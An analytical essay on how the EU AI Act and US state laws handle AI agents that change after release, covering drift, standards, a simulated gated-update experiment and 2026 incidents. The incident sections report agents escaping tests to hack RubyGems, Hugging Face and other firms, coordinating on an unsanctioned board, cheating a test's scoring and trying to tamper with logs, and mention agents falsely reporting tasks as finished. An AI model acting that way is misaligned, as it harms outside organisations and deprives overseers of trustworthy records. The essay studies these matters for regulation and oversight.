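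*AI Agents Across the Atlantic*, a paper published by Stanford Law School, extends the concern to the foreign-controlled models, cloud services and data centres that agents run on. It argues that dependence on these creates unequal control and accountability between the EU and the US. A European provider could approve every tool its agent uses and still depend on an American company for the model that chooses among them. The paper also warns that calling tools during a task gives attackers more ways in and makes the agent's chain of actions harder to see.

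"Structurally inadequate" is too strong for the hiring agent. Its provider could block connections to any service outside an approved list, so people would still choose the country and the supplier. Jones's argument is much stronger for agents that customers buy because they can find and use new services, such as one that compares suppliers across Europe and places orders. An approved list would remove most of the reason for having such an agent.

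### Exclusions, contracts and accidental providers

Defenders of the current rules can reply that a provider is free to exclude uses it doesn't want to support. Excluding them warns customers, and under Article 25(2) it frees the provider from having to help a customer who turns the product into a high-risk system anyway. But CERRE notes that the separate duty on suppliers in Article 25(4) has no matching exception, so a provider that has forbidden high-risk uses might still have to cooperate if a customer builds its product into a high-risk system.

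An exclusion in a contract binds only the customer. It affects what the agent does only if the provider builds it into the harness, for example by blocking the agent from scoring people or by making it stop and ask when it finds job applications. The Act doesn't make clear whether a provider needs technical safeguards like these to support an exclusion, or how strong they should be, and CERRE wants guidance on both.

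The Commission could decide that an exclusion counts only if the provider has taken reasonable steps to make the agent follow it. The Act's new ban on non-consensual sexual images already takes a provider's precautions into account similarly. Under such a test, the provider in the inbox case could rely on its exclusion if it had tested its agent on HR inboxes and blocked it from scoring applicants, but not if it had only written a clause excluding that use.

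Companies can use contracts to get some of the information they lack. AAIF advises that agent builders need enough information from their model and tool suppliers to test the whole system. It also advises that a useful record shows what the agent requested, what happened, and which model and policy version were active. The hiring agent's provider could require employers to report new tools and the model maker to give notice before replacing the model.

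Reports from customers matter because, as CERRE notes, a provider serving many customers through an online interface may be unable to monitor how they all use its system. Contracts help least with tools an agent chooses for itself, because the provider has no agreement with the tools' owners. A small provider may also have little power to negotiate better terms with a large model maker.

The best argument for caution is CERRE's warning that many deployers would become providers of high-risk systems if a slight connection to a listed use were enough to trigger Article 25(1)(c). Suppose 10,000 employers use the same assistant, and their HR staff sometimes ask it to summarise CVs. Each employer might have to assess the assistant, write its technical documentation and monitor its performance, although only the assistant's maker knows how it works. Most would do this badly, and the 10,000 assessments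 would largely repeat one another.

That is a strong reason not to turn ordinary users into providers, but it doesn't justify leaving the duties with nobody. The draft guidelines' rule on vaguely described products would place them on the assistant's maker, which could do one assessment for all its customers. The maker would probably pass on the cost or stop the assistant from working on hiring at all. Either seems better than leaving applicants without protection because the agent that rejected them was intended for organizing email.

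Donnelly thinks that Commission guidance could explain how the roles of provider and deployer apply to agents, and that codes of practice could include a request for model makers to support the logging of tool use. But in Donnelly's view, guidance can't extend either role to the owner of an outside service who doesn't know that an agent is using it. That would take new legislation. The Commission's power to add to the list of high-risk uses wouldn't help either, because it changes which systems are high-risk without changing which companies have duties.

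## Whether a provider can prove that a changing agent still complies

Even when the law clearly identifies a provider, as it does for the hiring agent, that company still has to show that the agent meets the AI Act's requirements months after release. Nannini and colleagues generally think the Act can be applied to agents, but they conclude that a high-risk agent with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently go on sale in the EU. Drift means any change in a deployed agent's behavior since its provider assessed it.

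### The argument about untraceable drift

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A provider may sell a high-risk system in the EU only if the system meets the Act's requirements and the provider has shown this in a conformity assessment.
2. To meet the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring, the provider must be able to show that the agent still behaves within the limits it assessed, and to notice when it doesn't.
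3. If an agent's drift is untraceable, its provider can do neither.
4. Therefore the provider may not sell the agent in the EU.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise restates the law and the third is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on the second. Nannini and colleagues base that premise on several articles, none of which states it on its own. The monitoring duty supports it best, because a provider that can't detect an agent's changes can't evaluate whether the agent still complies.

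The number of agents this rules out depends on how much tracing the law requires. An agent that uses one of k tools at each of n steps can follow up to kⁿ different sequences. For the hiring agent, three approved tools and ten steps give up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, and adding its email helper raises that to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. No provider can test every sequence, so if the law required a complete account of an agent's behaviour, hardly any agent built on a language model could comply, even one that never changed.

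The Act requires less than that. Accuracy and robustness must reach an "appropriate" level, and oversight measures must be appropriate and proportionate. Nannini and colleagues accept that a provider doesn't have to solve the problems of tracing an agent before selling it. They write that the provider must instead identify these problems in its risk management, describe in its technical documents how it reduces them, and monitor the agent well enough to detect when those measures fall short.

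This makes the conclusion narrower than it first sounds, and the narrower version seems right. The hiring agent's provider could sell an agent that drifts if the provider repeated its bias test every month, recorded every new tool and had a plan for a bad result. The provider couldn't sell one if it couldn't tell whether the agent had changed.

"Currently" is wrong, however, because the high-risk duties had not begun to apply when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026. They called their conclusion the present legal position and not a future risk, but the duties were not due to start until that August. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the Act's high-risk requirements don't stop anyone from selling a hiring agent whose drift is untraceable.

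Providers still have reasons to start keeping records now. A provider that relies on the exemption for agents already on the market may have to show what has changed in its agent. The EU's revised product liability law, which takes effect in late 2026, also covers software. Nannini and colleagues expect courts to treat a breach of the AI Act as strong evidence that a product was defective.

### What the European standards are meant to provide

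The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards for high-risk systems. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must prove that it complies with the Act's general wording.

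The first standard to reach that stage was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament's research service reported on 21 October that the others were still in development. The ones most relevant to a changing agent are:

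| Standard | What it should help a provider show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | It has working procedures for controlling the system throughout its life (Article 17) | In effect since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | It keeps finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 9) | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | The system records enough to trace what happened (Article 12) | Draft |
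| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | People can supervise the system effectively (Article 14) | Draft |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | The system resists attacks, including those specific to AI (Article 15) | Draft |

The draft standards are still changing. In January 2026, prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed them as three separate parts. Its list of major standards has no separate title for accuracy and robustness, previously the second part, although these are the requirements that drift is most likely to breach.

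A provider can therefore gain a presumption today that it has a proper procedure for reviewing changes to its agent, but not yet that the agent has stayed robust, that its logs are adequate or that its tools are secure. Nannini and colleagues also stress that the standards depend on one another. The quality management standard requires a provider to identify every requirement that applies and choose a way to meet each one, so it is of limited use until the other standards exist. The risk management draft alone had received more than 400 requests for reconsideration.

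A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. But most of the general technical standards for the Cyber Resilience Act aren't due until 30 October 2027, about six weeks before its main requirements apply. They cover conventional matters such as authentication and encryption, but not how a provider can check a tool that its agent has written.

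### What the drafts cover on agents

Most of the drafts are confidential, so the public knows little about how they cover agents. Nannini and colleagues worked from the January 2026 versions but could cite clauses only from the quality management standard, which had been through public consultation. They inferred much of what they write about the other standards from the Act's requirements.

The drafts do give a few details. The risk management draft requires a provider to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is in operation. The cybersecurity draft identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. It also gives the example of an email assistant that needs to read messages but doesn't need to send or delete them, and so should only have permission to read. By the same principle, the hiring agent's code-writing sandbox would have no means of sending email.

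Nannini and colleagues identify three things the standards don't cover:

- agents that delegate work to other agents;
- memory that builds up from one session to the next;
- agents that find and connect to tools outside their original list.

The hiring agent changes through memory and new tools. Even if its provider followed every standard in full, it would still have to write its own rules for both, with no presumption that those rules were good enough.

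The first editions may not fill these gaps, though later ones could. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure, which they called exceptional and temporary, for the most delayed drafts. A draft that passes public consultation now skips the usual formal vote, and comments from the consultation wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Even if an expert commented that the logging draft didn't cover self-made tools, the first published standard could still omit them. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which follows the committee's work, reported that a new calendar also set strict time limits on resolving comments.

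### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It argues that the people writing harmonised standards should work as openly as lawmakers because EU courts treat those standards as part of EU law.

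The European Commission told the Ombudsman that standard-setting is private, market-driven and based on consensus. It said it can reject a finished standard but cannot interfere in the technical content. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The committee must report every six months on how it has involved smaller companies and civil society.

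The extent of industry's influence is hard to establish because the Commission also said it has no documents showing which organisations the experts work for. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, did contribute to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

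The dispute matters for changing agents because the standards could decide how much a provider must log and how often it must retest. The committee couldn't write a usable standard without the companies that build agents, which know best what is technically possible. But those companies also pay for the logging, so they have an interest in a lenient standard.

### Records that separate drift from chance

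A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a change in an agent's results doesn't prove that the agent has changed. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider can tell drift from ordinary variation only if it saves versions of the agent's tools, memory and instructions that it can run again.

Suppose the hiring agent's provider keeps a fixed set of 200 sample CVs and a copy of the agent as released. It runs that copy on the CVs 20 times, and the agent shortlists between 30% and 34% of the older applicants. Six months later, the current agent shortlists between 22% and 25% of them. The ranges don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The provider then runs the current agent with its original memory restored, and the figure returns to 32%. The provider now knows that the notes on past candidates in the agent's memory caused the drift, and can delete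 them. Without the sample CVs and the saved agent, it would know only that shortlists had changed, perhaps because different people had applied.

The minimum that Nannini and colleagues recommend has four parts:

- dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and the rules that bind it, saved at set intervals;
- continuous measurement of its behaviour against the results from the first assessment;
- automatic alerts that trigger a reassessment when a measure passes a set limit;
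- a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification.

Periodic copies could miss a tool that the agent creates and deletes between copies, so the harness should also record each tool when the agent saves it. The records should come from the harness and the connected systems, because an agent's own account can be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed that they hadn't.

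Methods for measuring drift are less mature than methods for recording it. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that proposes an Agent Stability Index for groups of agents and distinguishes drift in meaning, coordination and behaviour. The study found that performance worsened unevenly over time, in patterns that current monitoring tools aren't designed to detect. Nannini and colleagues also report that researchers have almost no validated tests for systems of several agents, and that none of the popular frameworks for building agents, including LangChain and AutoGen, produces logs that are good enough for the Act.

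Permissions are the second part of the proposed answer. A model may not follow a rule that exists only in its instructions, so a dependable limit has to be built into the software that connects the model to other systems. Nannini and colleagues recommend issuing access keys for one action at a time and logging whether a person or the agent started each action. This makes compliance easier to prove, because a provider that has blocked an action in software doesn't have to predict whether the model will attempt it. The work is manageable for a product with a few tools, but no ready-made system exists for a platform where customers can connect hundreds.

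Keeping more records creates another problem, because the hiring agent's memory contains personal data. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents, which Nannini and colleagues summarise. Under the guidance, companies should separate an agent's memory by user and purpose, limit how long they keep it, and be able to erase a person's data. If an applicant asks for erasure, the provider may have to remove their data from 26 weekly copies of the memory as well as the live one. The provider would then no longer have an exact record of the agent as it was when it ranked that person. Using invented CVs for the regular tests avoids part of the problem.

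### Testing a change before the agent keeps it

Saved versions help a provider find and undo a harmful change after it happens. A provider can also test each change before it takes effect. Akhtyamov's October 2026 bank simulation measured how well such testing works.

Each run contains 23,000 alerts about people whose names match a formal designation, bad press or a list of politically exposed people, and who own part of a company. At first, the correct rule is to flag a person if the match is of a relevant kind and the stake is at least 25%. After 70% of the alerts, the supervisor reinterprets the rule in one of three ways:

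- **Threshold:** the required stake rises to 30%, 40% or 50%.
- **Scope:** some kinds of match, such as minor bad press, no longer count by themselves.
- **Structure:** the stake is now calculated along the whole chain of ownership. Someone who owns 60% of a firm that owns 40% of the company has an effective stake of 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, so the bank should clear them. The old check looks at one layer only and flags them.

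All three changes make the old check flag too many people. Akhtyamov tested each change at three levels of severity, with ten runs at each level, for a total of 90 runs. A program uses the errors analysts have found to propose small edits to the check, such as a different threshold. If no edit passes the gate in three rounds, the program tries replacing the whole check with another from a small library.

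The gate compares the current and proposed versions on past alerts, which it relabels under the new rule. It measures the improvement with the formula given earlier, g = (b − c) / n, for b errors fixed and c introduced among n cases. The estimated variance of g is:

s² = (b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³

The gate admits a change only if the improvement is too large to be a plausible result of chance and the change spoils no more than 0.5% of the m past decisions that were right before. If r is the number it spoils, the rule is:

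g − 1.96s > 0 and r / m ≤ 0.005

One rejected change shows why the gate needs both conditions. After a structural reinterpretation, the program proposed to stop counting formal designations as a reason to flag anyone. Among 4,561 people who should have been cleared, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4, so g = 283 / 4,561, or 6.2 percentage points. The 95% interval was 5.5 to 6.9 points, well above zero. But the change would have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) wrong, mostly by clearing people the bank should have flagged. The gate rejected it, along with 24 other proposals. It then accepted a check on the effective stake, which cut the false-alarm rate by 26.3 points and made only 0.31% of the correct decisions wrong.

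None of the 144 changes that the gate admitted increased errors on past alerts that Akhtyamov had held back from it. The ungated version, with its simpler check for fewer visible errors, admitted 550 changes, including the 309 harmful ones. The averages for new alerts show how the two versions differed, with false alarms first and missed flags second:

| Reinterpretation | No change to the check | Changes without the gate | Changes with the gate |
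|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, medium | 28.0% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
| Scope, medium | 36.9% / 1.8% | 2.0% / 79.7% | 2.0% / 1.8% |
| Structure, medium | 27.4% / 1.9% | 2.0% / 32.7% | 2.0% / 1.9% |
| Structure, severe | 34.5% / 1.8% | 2.1% / 48.0% | 18.1% / 1.8% |

In the medium scope case, the ungated version had stopped flagging four out of five people it should have caught. A bank that tracked only false alarms would have thought this version was working at least as well as the gated one. The simpler check can also work when the obvious repair is the right one, as in the threshold row.

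In the severe structural case, the strict 0.5% limit blocked the correct repair in half of the runs. The simulation flips 2% of decisions at random, and the repair altered so many decisions that this noise pushed it over the limit. Doubling the limit to 1% let the repair through in all ten runs without admitting a harmful change. Akhtyamov proposes scaling the limit to the expected noise.

The gate also writes a record of each decision before a change takes effect. Every record includes a code calculated from the previous record, so deleting or reordering records breaks the chain. All 43,814 records from the experiments passed this check. The check proves that nobody has altered the sequence, but not that the tests behind each record were good.

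### How far the simulation's results reach

The simulation used synthetic data and no language model, and the right repair was always in the library, so it is better evidence about the gate than about real agents. A language model writing its own code would propose stranger changes and might never propose the correct one.

The finding that no admitted change did harm is weaker evidence for the gate than it appears. Akhtyamov points out that the held-back alerts came from the same period as the ones the gate used, and the same rule decided the right answers for both, so a change that passed on one set would almost always pass on the other. The comparison with the ungated version is better evidence. The simulation also had no data on age, sex or ethnicity, so it can't show whether a gate would catch a growing bias like the hiring agent's.

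A gate of this kind might help a provider use the Act's exception for changes planned in advance. Akhtyamov suggests that the provider could include the list of possible edits, the library and the admission rule in its technical documents before release, so that every change the agent could make would be pre-determined. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, but no regulator has reviewed it.

It would also give up much of what makes tool creation useful. The hiring agent's email helper is free-form code that no list could have contained. The admission rule wouldn't work for it either, because the rule depends on counting right and wrong decisions, and sending an email can't be scored that way. The provider would need other tests for such a tool, such as a security scan and a check that its messages reach the log. Rankings are also hard to score as right or wrong, since recruiters often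 disagree about who the best candidate is. For notes, the provider could test each week's batch for bias before the agent used it.

### When the model itself changes

Akhtyamov's gate tests only changes to the harness. If the company that hosts the underlying model updates it, the agent may behave differently with the same harness. The gate then has nothing to test, and the log still shows an unbroken series of approved versions. Akhtyamov lists this as a risk that the design does not address.

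To reduce this problem, Akhtyamov recommends that providers keep the model version and the settings that control its output fixed, record what outside tools return, and regularly run a set of standard prompts to check whether the answers have changed. If the hiring agent's provider ran its 200 sample CVs every night, it would probably notice a changed model by the next morning. It could then stop the agent, or return to the earlier model if the supplier still offered it.

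## Whether the rules reach agents in testing and internal use

Most of the AI Act's controls on changing agents, including the substantial modification test and post-market monitoring, start when a provider releases the agent. In 2026, however, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' systems while still being tested. In at least one case, the agents had built on one another's work.

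### The incidents of 2026

In May, the maintainers of RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, suspended new account registrations because of what looked like an attack (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). Four months later, independent researchers linked the attack to OpenAI. They say its agents flooded the registry with 2,000 packages and tried to steal access keys (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*).

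The link to OpenAI is based on clues in the packages. The clue that most persuades Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, is that the packages collected files resembling those in another incident that OpenAI had already confirmed. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to gather public information, and that it couldn't confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, "OpenAI did not report a safety incident").

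The code in the packages appeared to come from a language model. If the researchers are right, the agents wrote their own software to complete a task, much as the hiring agent wrote its email helper. The evidence doesn't establish whether later agents reused software that earlier agents had made.

The incident that OpenAI had already confirmed took place on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI's agents occupied the site for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In effect, they had a shared memory outside their harness. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers save regular copies of each agent's own memory, but those copies would not have captured the shared memory on the wiki.

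In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two staff members of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

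Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, reports that the agents took less than four hours to develop a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days researching together how to make the scoring software accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs.

This is the clearest case of agents both building on earlier agents' work and trying to change the conditions of their own assessment. The attempt to tamper with the logs is especially relevant to drift, because a provider can't use a record to prove compliance if the agent can edit it. The investigators had only six days to study 1,200 agents, and OpenAI could redact their report. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

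OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Foo, 2026). In September Google made a similar disclosure about a Gemini model. According to Soares (2026), the model had believed its actions were within the scope of the test. An outside laboratory ran the test, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

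Neither account of the Google case describes agents that pooled their work or altered their own conditions. A model can mistake a real company for part of an exercise without having changed. The case is therefore better evidence of how companies contain their tests than of tool creation or drift.

### What counts as a release

The AI Act takes two starting points from product law. A company places a system or model on the market when it first supplies that system or model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business, even free of charge. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or uses the system itself in the EU for its intended purpose.

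Article 2 of the Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

For the hiring agent, these rules would work roughly as follows:

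- The provider tests the agent on invented CVs in a sandbox. This is exempt.
- An employer tries out the unfinished agent on real applicants. This is real-world testing, which the Act allows only under conditions that include a national authority's approval and, normally, the applicants' informed consent.
- The provider never sells the agent but uses it in the EU to choose its own staff. This puts the agent into service, so the high-risk duties will apply from December 2027.

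The EU's rules therefore still apply to a high-risk system that is only used internally. It is less clear how they treat a test that goes wrong. Suppose the agent writes its email helper during a sandbox test, gets out of the sandbox and sends rejections to real people whose addresses were in the test data. The provider had planned only a laboratory test. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on how it performs. That wording supports the provider's case that this was not real-world testing, since the messages were an accident and nobody was gathering data from them.

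Under an alternative reading, whether a test needs approval would depend on what happened instead of what the provider planned. This would give the provider a stronger reason to secure its sandbox, but it would make the approval system awkward to run, because a provider might learn only after a test that it had needed approval.

For models, the Act has no equivalent of "putting into service", so the main trigger is placing the model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. CERRE says the definitions that need to be made workable include the point at which internal use or research becomes "placing on the market", for both systems and models.

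### The Commission's lifecycle argument

The European Commission says that makers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life. In its reply to Soares, it said that this life runs from "the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training and normally happens months before a release. On this view, the July tests fell within the period the duties cover.

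The Act partly supports this argument. The duty to notify the AI Office that a model will cross the computing threshold can arise before release. Recital 97 of the preamble exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

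There is also a practical argument for applying the rules before release. A developer can't properly assess a model's risks in the week before launch if dangerous behaviour appeared three months earlier and nobody recorded it. Loss of control may also be more likely during testing, when developers deliberately give a model difficult tasks and may have switched off some safeguards to see what it can do.

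Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less sure. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, which relies on concepts such as "placing on the market", and that experts haven't agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model that its maker is still testing. Using the Office's powers on an unreleased model "raises complex interpretive questions", he said. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe the Act as covering providers that place systems or models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based.

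How serious this doubt is depends on what happens to the model. If a company runs a new test on a model that it already sells in the EU, the duties clearly apply because the model is on the market. If the company is testing a model that it later releases, the Commission's reading is plausible, because the duties can cover the model's earlier history. But the AI Office might have to wait for the release to have a secure legal basis for acting, and by then the incident would be months old.

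The Commission's position is weakest for a model that its developer never releases. A developer could keep its most capable model for its own research and use it to run thousands of agents that write tools and share notes. The preamble's "always" suggests that the duties apply to such a model, but the research exemption, which is in the binding part of the Act, suggests that they don't.

### What the AI Office can do about a test

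The AI Office was already responsible for general-purpose models before August 2026 but could only engage with their makers informally. Since 2 August it can compel them, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. According to the European Commission, the rules it now enforces cover risks that include large-scale harm from loss of control and cyber offence.

The Office can demand information, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and require its maker to reduce a risk. It can also require the maker to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These last three powers are the most severe, but they do little about a model in testing because it is not yet on sale. Information requests and evaluations would be far more useful, if they apply to such a model.

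Timing also limits the powers. The RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents both happened before 2 August, although the makers' duties had applied since the previous year. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), but that extra time doesn't help a company whose agents run on a newer model.

Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools but doubts that it would prevent another incident. A company can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and switched to another. Pandit told Soares that regulators should say what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem. They could also check whether companies are keeping their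 promises under the Code of Practice. Tech Policy Press lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as signatories.

Pandit's example would suit agents that make tools, because an agent without internet access can still write an email program, but the program can't reach anyone. The measure would also work on the next model the company tested, provided the AI Office could apply it to the company's testing in general rather than to one named model.

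Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient. He told Soares that the Office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise, and that the EU needs clearer rules, enforcement and fines that deter irresponsible companies. His view of the legal powers partly answers Pandit, since the power to require mitigation could include limits on internet access. It doesn't answer Gori, because Benifei describes the power to restrict or recall as applying to models "placed on the EU market". More staff would help the Office investigate a test but wouldn't settle whether it has the right to do so.

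Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex (2026) that the Act is "not enough to regulate frontier AI models", particularly on cybersecurity.

### The incident report that OpenAI didn't file

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information about them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report to market surveillance authorities (DLA Piper, 2025), so the hiring agent's provider would report to those authorities rather than to the AI Office.

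The duty depends on what counts as a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers the same harms as the Code of Practice's reporting deadlines, except that it leaves out cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has said that serious incidents include such breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, and it and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before going public. Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a reportable incident arguably doesn't cover it, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed.

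A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, and said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. OpenAI describes harmless tasks and public information, which would leave little to report, but the researchers say its agents forced a public registry to stop accepting new users.

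The wiki is even harder to classify. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a disused website full of agents' messages doesn't clearly count as either. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI hadn't reported the incident. The Next Web later reported that the Commission had confirmed a report existed, though the Commission's spokesperson wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it.

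That gap matters for agents that change because an incident must cause harm to be reportable, and agents that leave notes for one another can become more capable for weeks without harming anyone. If the AI Office had learned of the wiki in the spring, it would have had a useful warning before the Hugging Face attack. A rule requiring reports of agents communicating outside approved channels would have covered the wiki, but the Act has none.

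A reporting duty also works only if the company knows what its agents have done. Willison sees two possible reasons why OpenAI, by the researchers' account, hadn't told RubyGems that it was responsible. Either it couldn't find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and chose not to say. The Act doesn't deal well with the second possibility, because Article 55 requires companies to report to regulators but not to the organisation that the agents attacked.

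An Australian case shows why the victim might want to be told directly. An OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In September it announced an internal framework for faster disclosure, which it can change at any time.

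### Enforcement since September

By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act, according to MLex. The Commission asked how the companies protect their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. Soares reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said such requests are not enough by themselves to enforce the Act.

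In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), they concerned the summer's incidents, and the AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which broke the story, called this an investigation. Legally, a request for information comes before formal proceedings and doesn't commit the Office to opening any.

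Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

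In a case about the July tests, the Commission would have to defend its lifecycle argument in detail. The companies could answer that the models were in testing and therefore exempt. They could also avoid the argument by promising better safeguards, which might make testing safer but would not clarify the law.

### State laws in the United States

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped a test. The main federal hacking law isn't much help, because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta point out that it is hard to identify that person when an agent acts by itself. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

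Three states have gone further with laws on the developers of the most advanced models:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From the start of 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
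| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | From 2028 |

California's law explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk. These duties apply even if the model is never sold, so the law avoids the EU dispute over when a model reaches the market. The New York and Illinois laws resemble California's and probably treat internal use similarly.

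The states' definition of an incident is much narrower than their view of risk. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
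- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the last item could apply. The agents tried to tamper with logs, which looks like an effort to get around monitoring. The item excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out, but that exclusion might not apply because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. The state would also have to show a higher risk of catastrophe, which would be difficult.

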